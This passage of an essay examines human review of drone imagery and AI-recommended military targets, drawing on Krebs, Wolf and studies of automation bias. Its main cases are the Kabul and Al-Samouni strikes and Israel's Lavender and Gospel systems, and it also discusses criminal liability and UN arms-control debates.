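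Krebs also proposes routinely comparing imagery with other sources and giving non-visual information more prominence. The comparison has to be routine because a person who feels certain has no reason to ask for one. The Al-Samouni attack is the clearest case for this proposal, because the ground battalion's knowledge could have corrected the image. In Kabul, the same rule might have forced someone to deal with the late report of a delay.

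Her fourth proposal is to train crews and commanders to understand the limits of the view from above, its potential to dehumanise people, and their own biases. This most directly addresses the Kabul analysts' habit of interpreting everything to fit the warning. But people who know about confirmation bias can still fall into it, and Krebs cites no experiment in which such training reduced mistaken identifications. Red-teaming might work better, with one analyst arguing that the driver is innocent and having the authority to ask what an innocent driver would be doing differently.

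Finally, investigators should examine how people and machines worked together and compare what the force expected with what happened. The Al-Samouni investigators found only that someone had misread a grainy image. They did not ask why, or why such a poor image had so much influence.

These measures would not have fixed every problem at Kunduz. The aircraft took off without its list of protected sites, and preventing that requires better equipment and a stricter departure procedure. Cross-checking and passing on dissent also take time. For most of the day, the forces in Kabul had hours to do both, but a crew under fire may have only seconds.

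### The case for wider criminal liability

Krebs would let individuals keep their legal protection and use investigations to improve later decisions. One argument for this approach is that people speak more freely when they do not fear prosecution. Facing prosecution, the analyst who admitted noticing movement too late might have taken a lawyer's advice to say nothing. The weakness is that an armed force usually investigates itself and can ignore what it learns.

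Several recent writers want criminal law to cover more people, including some far from the battlefield. International criminal law already covers more than the person who fires, and *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* lists the other ways of taking part, among them aiding and abetting a crime and failing to prevent or punish one committed by a subordinate. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) argues that when AI shapes targeting, design choices or training data may cause unlawful harm. *Contemporary accomplices?*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog in October 2026, discusses whether companies that supply AI targeting systems could be liable.

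Scharf and Bazzy offer a detailed plan that would need no new treaty. They reject strict liability, which would convict people without proof of fault, and propose adapting two existing doctrines.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about. Scharf and Bazzy would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". The duty to train soldiers would become a duty to design and test the software properly, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor it and be able to stop it. Discipline would fall on the people behind the system. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders of the parts they control.

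Command responsibility normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no intent. If neither the system nor the person who approved its recommendation intended to attack civilians, it is unclear what crime the commander failed to prevent. The lower standard of "should have known" does not resolve this, because it concerns the commander's state of mind, not the subordinate's.

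Their other route is accessory liability, with the AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Katanga, who supplied weapons and support for an attack on the village of Bogoro but did not carry out the killings himself. On their reading, someone who knowingly contributes to a system with foreseeable unlawful results can be an accessory. Justice in Conflict cites the same case as one in which the court refused to base liability on foreseeing and accepting a risk. The second reading seems closer to the Statute, because Article 25(3)(d) covers contributions to a group with a common criminal purpose, made either to further that purpose or knowing that the group intends to commit the crime. Katanga's militia had such a purpose, but the people who tracked Ahmadi's car did not, and most software engineers would not either.

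The proposal is more persuasive for errors that recur. If a force knows that one in twenty of its system's recommendations is wrong and acts on two thousand of them without further checks, its leaders can expect about a hundred mistaken attacks, even if they cannot tell which ones. That is much closer to knowledge than anything in the evidence on the Kabul strike. But every army knows that some of its strikes will go wrong, so a prosecutor would still need to explain why this practice was criminal when ordinary error is not. Evidence that commanders knew the error rate and refused an easy check would help.

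Others disagree about whether existing law is adequate. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the idea that targeting mistakes inevitably leave accountability gaps. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, wants rules that reach beyond individual human intent, although his subject is autonomous weapons.

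The same system can support both learning and liability. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, calls for compulsory disclosure of algorithms in reviews after a strike, independent investigators with binding rights of access, and liability under a treaty for civilian harm caused by AI. It models the investigations on international aviation, where rules keep accident investigations separate from proceedings to assign blame and restrict the use of witness statements outside the investigation. Military investigations would need similar protection, or analysts would have good reason to keep quiet.

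## AI-recommended targets and the person who reviews them

The analysts in Kabul watched one car for most of a day, but someone who reviews targets recommended by an AI system may have hundreds waiting. Krebs raised this problem in late October 2024, on the Canberra panel where she also warned about untraceable algorithms. According to Breaking Defense, a senior Australian official on the panel described the principle that a human decision-maker must always sit within the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Krebs thinks the presence of a person resolves little. She described human control as a matter of degree and said the question is "what can this human do?" She gave the example of 300 drones generating targets at the same moment. If each drone produced one target, a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need five hours, and many of the targets would have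 moved by then.

Krebs had also interviewed intelligence analysts, who worried about losing their skills. When software does much of the collecting and analysing, analysts stop doing the detailed work they once did on each target. The interviews don't show whether analysts have actually lost skills. But if they are right to worry, review would suffer, because a person who has never built a target file by hand would find it hard to tell when software has built a bad one.

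Krebs does not appear to have published a study of AI targeting since then.

### Lavender and Gospel

The two best-known AI systems that recommend targets are Lavender and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender reportedly proposes people, and Gospel mainly proposes buildings.

Much of the public account of Lavender comes from an investigation that +972 Magazine published in April 2024. As Wolf summarises it, the system analysed data on most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It looked for characteristics it had learned from known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Anyone who scored above a set threshold became a proposed target. An operator then checked that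 the person was male, because the groups had no known female operatives, and put him on the target list.

Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* relays the magazine's further claims that the system selected over 30,000 targets and that personnel ignored a false positive rate of 10 per cent. This must mean that about one in ten people on the list was not a militant, because wrongly flagging 10 per cent of all the civilians the system rated would have produced a list of more than 200,000 names. A reader comment beneath Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a passage saying that some reports also described operators approving a target in as little as 20 seconds.

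The Israeli military gives a different account. According to an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE, the military says it uses AI only to gather intelligence, at an early stage of developing a target. It says corroboration and legal review come later, and only a commander can decide to use force. AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, reported that the legal scholar Tal Mimran, who has taken part in such deliberations, calls Gospel a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard.

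Outside researchers Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think the early press reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. Wolf uses the magazine's account as an illustration without assuming it is true.

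The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An army can formally require several stages of review and still rush through them in a war. Mimran's point is that commanders are permitted to disregard a recommendation, while Krebs asked whether they are able to.

### Krebs's three pathways with a recommended target

Krebs argued that drone imagery affects the law by supplying facts, by changing which precautions are feasible, and by reducing doubt. Extending her argument to a ranked list of targets works better for some duties than for others.

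The software supplies a different kind of fact from the one needed to apply the principle of distinction. Wolf separates the features that make someone a lawful target from "proxy" features that merely tend to go with them. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, and his uniform is a very reliable proxy for that. Where fighters wear no uniform, a system has to combine many weak proxies. Rockets in the house at the edge of town would make it a lawful target, but visits from vans that also stop at known rocket stores only make it resemble one. A reviewer who sees the house at the top of a list of forty-one may feel that somebody has seen the rockets. Krebs worried that viewers forget what a camera has missed. A reviewer given a score may also not know what went into it.

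A number on a list is less vivid than live video, so salience here probably works through what the system leaves out. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines an aircraft with minutes of fuel left and a screen on which AI has highlighted one building. By then the software has determined which options the commander will consider.

The extension seems strongest for the duty of precautions. Wolf argues that the duty to verify a target applies at every stage, including choosing the method and features and setting the threshold, since carelessness at any stage can kill civilians. The first precaution would be to find out how often the system is wrong. He illustrates the choice of threshold with an example in which a person who shows every suspicious feature is a fighter 99 times in 100, but only half of all fighters show every feature. Accepting people who show nine-tenths of the features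 would find more fighters but also put more civilians on the list. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a large part of the legal decision before a reviewer sees any names.

Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Halving the errors of a system that is wrong 20% of the time therefore justifies much more delay than halving the errors of one that is wrong 1% of the time. Under this test, the analysts' worry about losing their skills also matters legally. Returning to slower human analysis is one possible precaution, but it has no benefit if nobody can still do that work well. The force would then be legally required to do less because it had let its analysts' skills decline.

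At Gaza harbour the forces relied on one reading of a video for several separate checks. A reviewer can make the same mistake by rechecking the data the system has already used and asking whether the result seems right. Wolf calls this a human plausibility test and distinguishes it from applying a feature that the system has not used. The reported check on Lavender's targets applied such a feature, the target's sex, but it was a weak check because it could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a civilian man.

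The pathway of doubt concerns the presumption that a person is a civilian. A rating of 90 means 90 per cent certainty only if about nine in ten people with that rating are fighters. Checking this requires going back after strikes to see who died. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, includes the criticism that Israel's military did too few of these assessments to improve how it used the systems.

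Proportionality fits least well, because a rating of one man does not indicate who lives with him. Other software can estimate that, and then Krebs's criticism of collateral damage figures applies almost unchanged. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces the habit of quantifying such judgements back to the Vietnam War and argues that commanders must exhaust their precautions before and while they weigh harm against advantage. Wolf observes that attacking people at home, as "Where's Daddy?" reportedly made possible, seems to maximise the harm to others. Even if a system identifies a man correctly, it can prompt an attack while his children are at home with him.

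Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, are more pessimistic than Wolf about the reviewer. They reject the idea that these systems merely assist a human decision. Drawing on reported Israeli practice, they argue that speed, cognitive bias and system error can distort oversight until people have little meaningful part in it. Wolf agrees that the human operator remains essential but looks for protections that do not depend on the operator. If Dorsey and Bo are right, those protections matter even more. Krebs's proposals for armed forces mostly concern the people who interpret and use the display, so they would need to be combined with Wolf's protections at earlier stages.

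### What happens when review time shrinks

The number of wrong targets left on the list depends heavily on the reviewer. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 per cent are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the 100 errors leaves 50 wrong targets.

Suppose this reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the 1,000 recommendations, or about 167 hours in total. The commander then cuts the time to 20 seconds each, and the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors, so 90 wrong targets remain. But the reviewer finishes in under six hours, and a force in a hurry will probably send more recommendations.

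| Review (invented figures) | Recommendations | Wrong | Caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes each | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 seconds each | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 seconds each for the original 167 hours | 30,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 |

The number of wrong targets in the last row is 54 times the original. The higher volume increases it thirtyfold, and poorer checking nearly doubles it again. Even if a reviewer could still catch half of the errors while spending 20 seconds on each target, they would approve 1,500 wrong targets.

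Not every approved target is struck, and analysts working without AI make mistakes too. Wolf notes that there is no inherent reason for AI to produce more false positives than people do. But if a force switched to a system with half the error rate of its analysts and struck ten times as many targets, it would hit five times as many wrong ones.

Armed forces want the extra targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* explains that in 2019 Israel announced a directorate for producing targets because its air force used to run out of known targets after a few weeks of fighting. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System needed twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than two thousand. In 2026, US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, partly thanks to AI, according to a *Washington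 Post* report cited by Georgia Tech (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but the figure doesn't measure review time, since planners had presumably prepared many of those targets long before.

### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

The illustration assumes that a hurried reviewer lets more errors through. Many lawyers go further and expect reviewers to defer to a machine because it is a machine. Krebs's evidence of such deference is fairly old and mostly comes from other settings. The simulation she cites for salience, published by McGuirl and colleagues in 2009, did not test what people do with an algorithm's advice.

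*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports a more direct test. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes using information from either the system or human intelligence officers. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from the officers, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject or discount machine advice even when it is useful.

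Showing participants more of the underlying information weakened the aversion. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that it eliminated the gap between the groups, but in the paper's abstract he claims only a reduction. He criticises legal scholars for repeating the claim about automation bias without testing it, and warns that his own result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

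The experiment is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. It does not show whether they catch its errors, because they could approve fewer strikes without getting better at choosing the right ones. A reviewer who distrusts the machine and rejects a fifth of the 1,000 recommendations at random will approve 800, and about 80 of those will still be wrong. The explanations, too, are an improvement only if they raise approval of sound recommendations more than of bad ones. The analysts in Kabul had plenty of detail and took nearly all of it as confirmation.

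Comparing two sources of advice also cannot show how strongly either one influences a reviewer. An officer's recommendation can anchor a commander as a machine's can, perhaps more strongly if the commander trusts the officer more. Soldiers in an experiment also know that researchers are watching them, and they have no quota to fill. A real operator may see the system give correct results for weeks. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) mentions research at Wharton that found people using AI language models spent less and less time checking the results.

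Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring errors. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy within seven or ten seconds. Each cadet gave an answer, received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

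The cadets resisted wrong advice from the AI considerably better than the public did. They switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials that the researchers compared, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Those trials include ones in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' adjusted estimates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

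The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 per cent. The cadets' figure probably overstates their distrust. It is based on 516 trials, roughly all the easier ones in which an AI gave advice, so it seems to include many in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

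The cadets probably benefited from committing to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas someone reviewing a list like Lavender's starts from the machine's answer. The comparison also covered only easier trials, in which cadets could check the aircraft against a guide. Nobody can check a man's membership of an armed group that way. The design could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Ashley Deeks's warning about protected sites concerned such errors.

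Aversion to automated advice can also lead to civilian deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training people to be generally suspicious of machines would therefore be a poor remedy. It would be better to train them to consider how well a system has been tested, as the cadets did. They were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. This only helps if the force gives its reviewers accurate information about the testing.

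These results count against the simplest version of Krebs's worry about automation bias. They matter less for the question she asked in Canberra, because even an unbiased reviewer cannot examine 300 targets at once. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that an organisation is at fault if it instructs staff, through standing procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

### The debate beyond autonomous weapons

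International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. The main forum is a group of government experts that meets under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's provisional text of May 2025 calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias, but the group still focuses on autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision-support systems: bring them into those talks, start a separate process, or give them no special treatment. They think all three are defensible and recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed.

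Krebs's work is a reason not to assume that giving a person the final say solves the problem. The existing talks include expertise on how people and machines interact, but they focus mainly on the risk that no human will be involved, while Krebs studies the problems that arise when one is. Leaving the matter to existing law would accomplish more than it might seem if states accepted Wolf's reading of the duty to verify. For outsiders to tell whether states had complied, states would have to disclose something about their thresholds and error rates.

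Before UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that decision support can degrade the judgement on which legal compliance depends. It fears that the standard of civilian protection will gradually fall as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment.

Shereshevsky is more concerned about lawful targets. IHL permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them, and armies have always left many alone, sometimes out of restraint and sometimes because they could not find or reach them all. In his example, a human process identifies a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates fifty a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An army could then cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany base this argument on theory rather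 than data, and he concedes that a bitter urban war might be about as destructive without AI.

Krebs's studies of mistaken strikes offer little help here, because even perfect identification would not reduce the number of lawful targets. Among other remedies, Shereshevsky and Shany explore a stricter proportionality rule, under which an AI-assisted strike would be presumed illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky sees a risk that defenders would respond by moving their forces among civilians. Krebs's reading of *Eye in the Sky* suggests another difficulty, since a legal threshold would give every commander the same reason as the film's colonel to press for a lower estimate of civilian harm.
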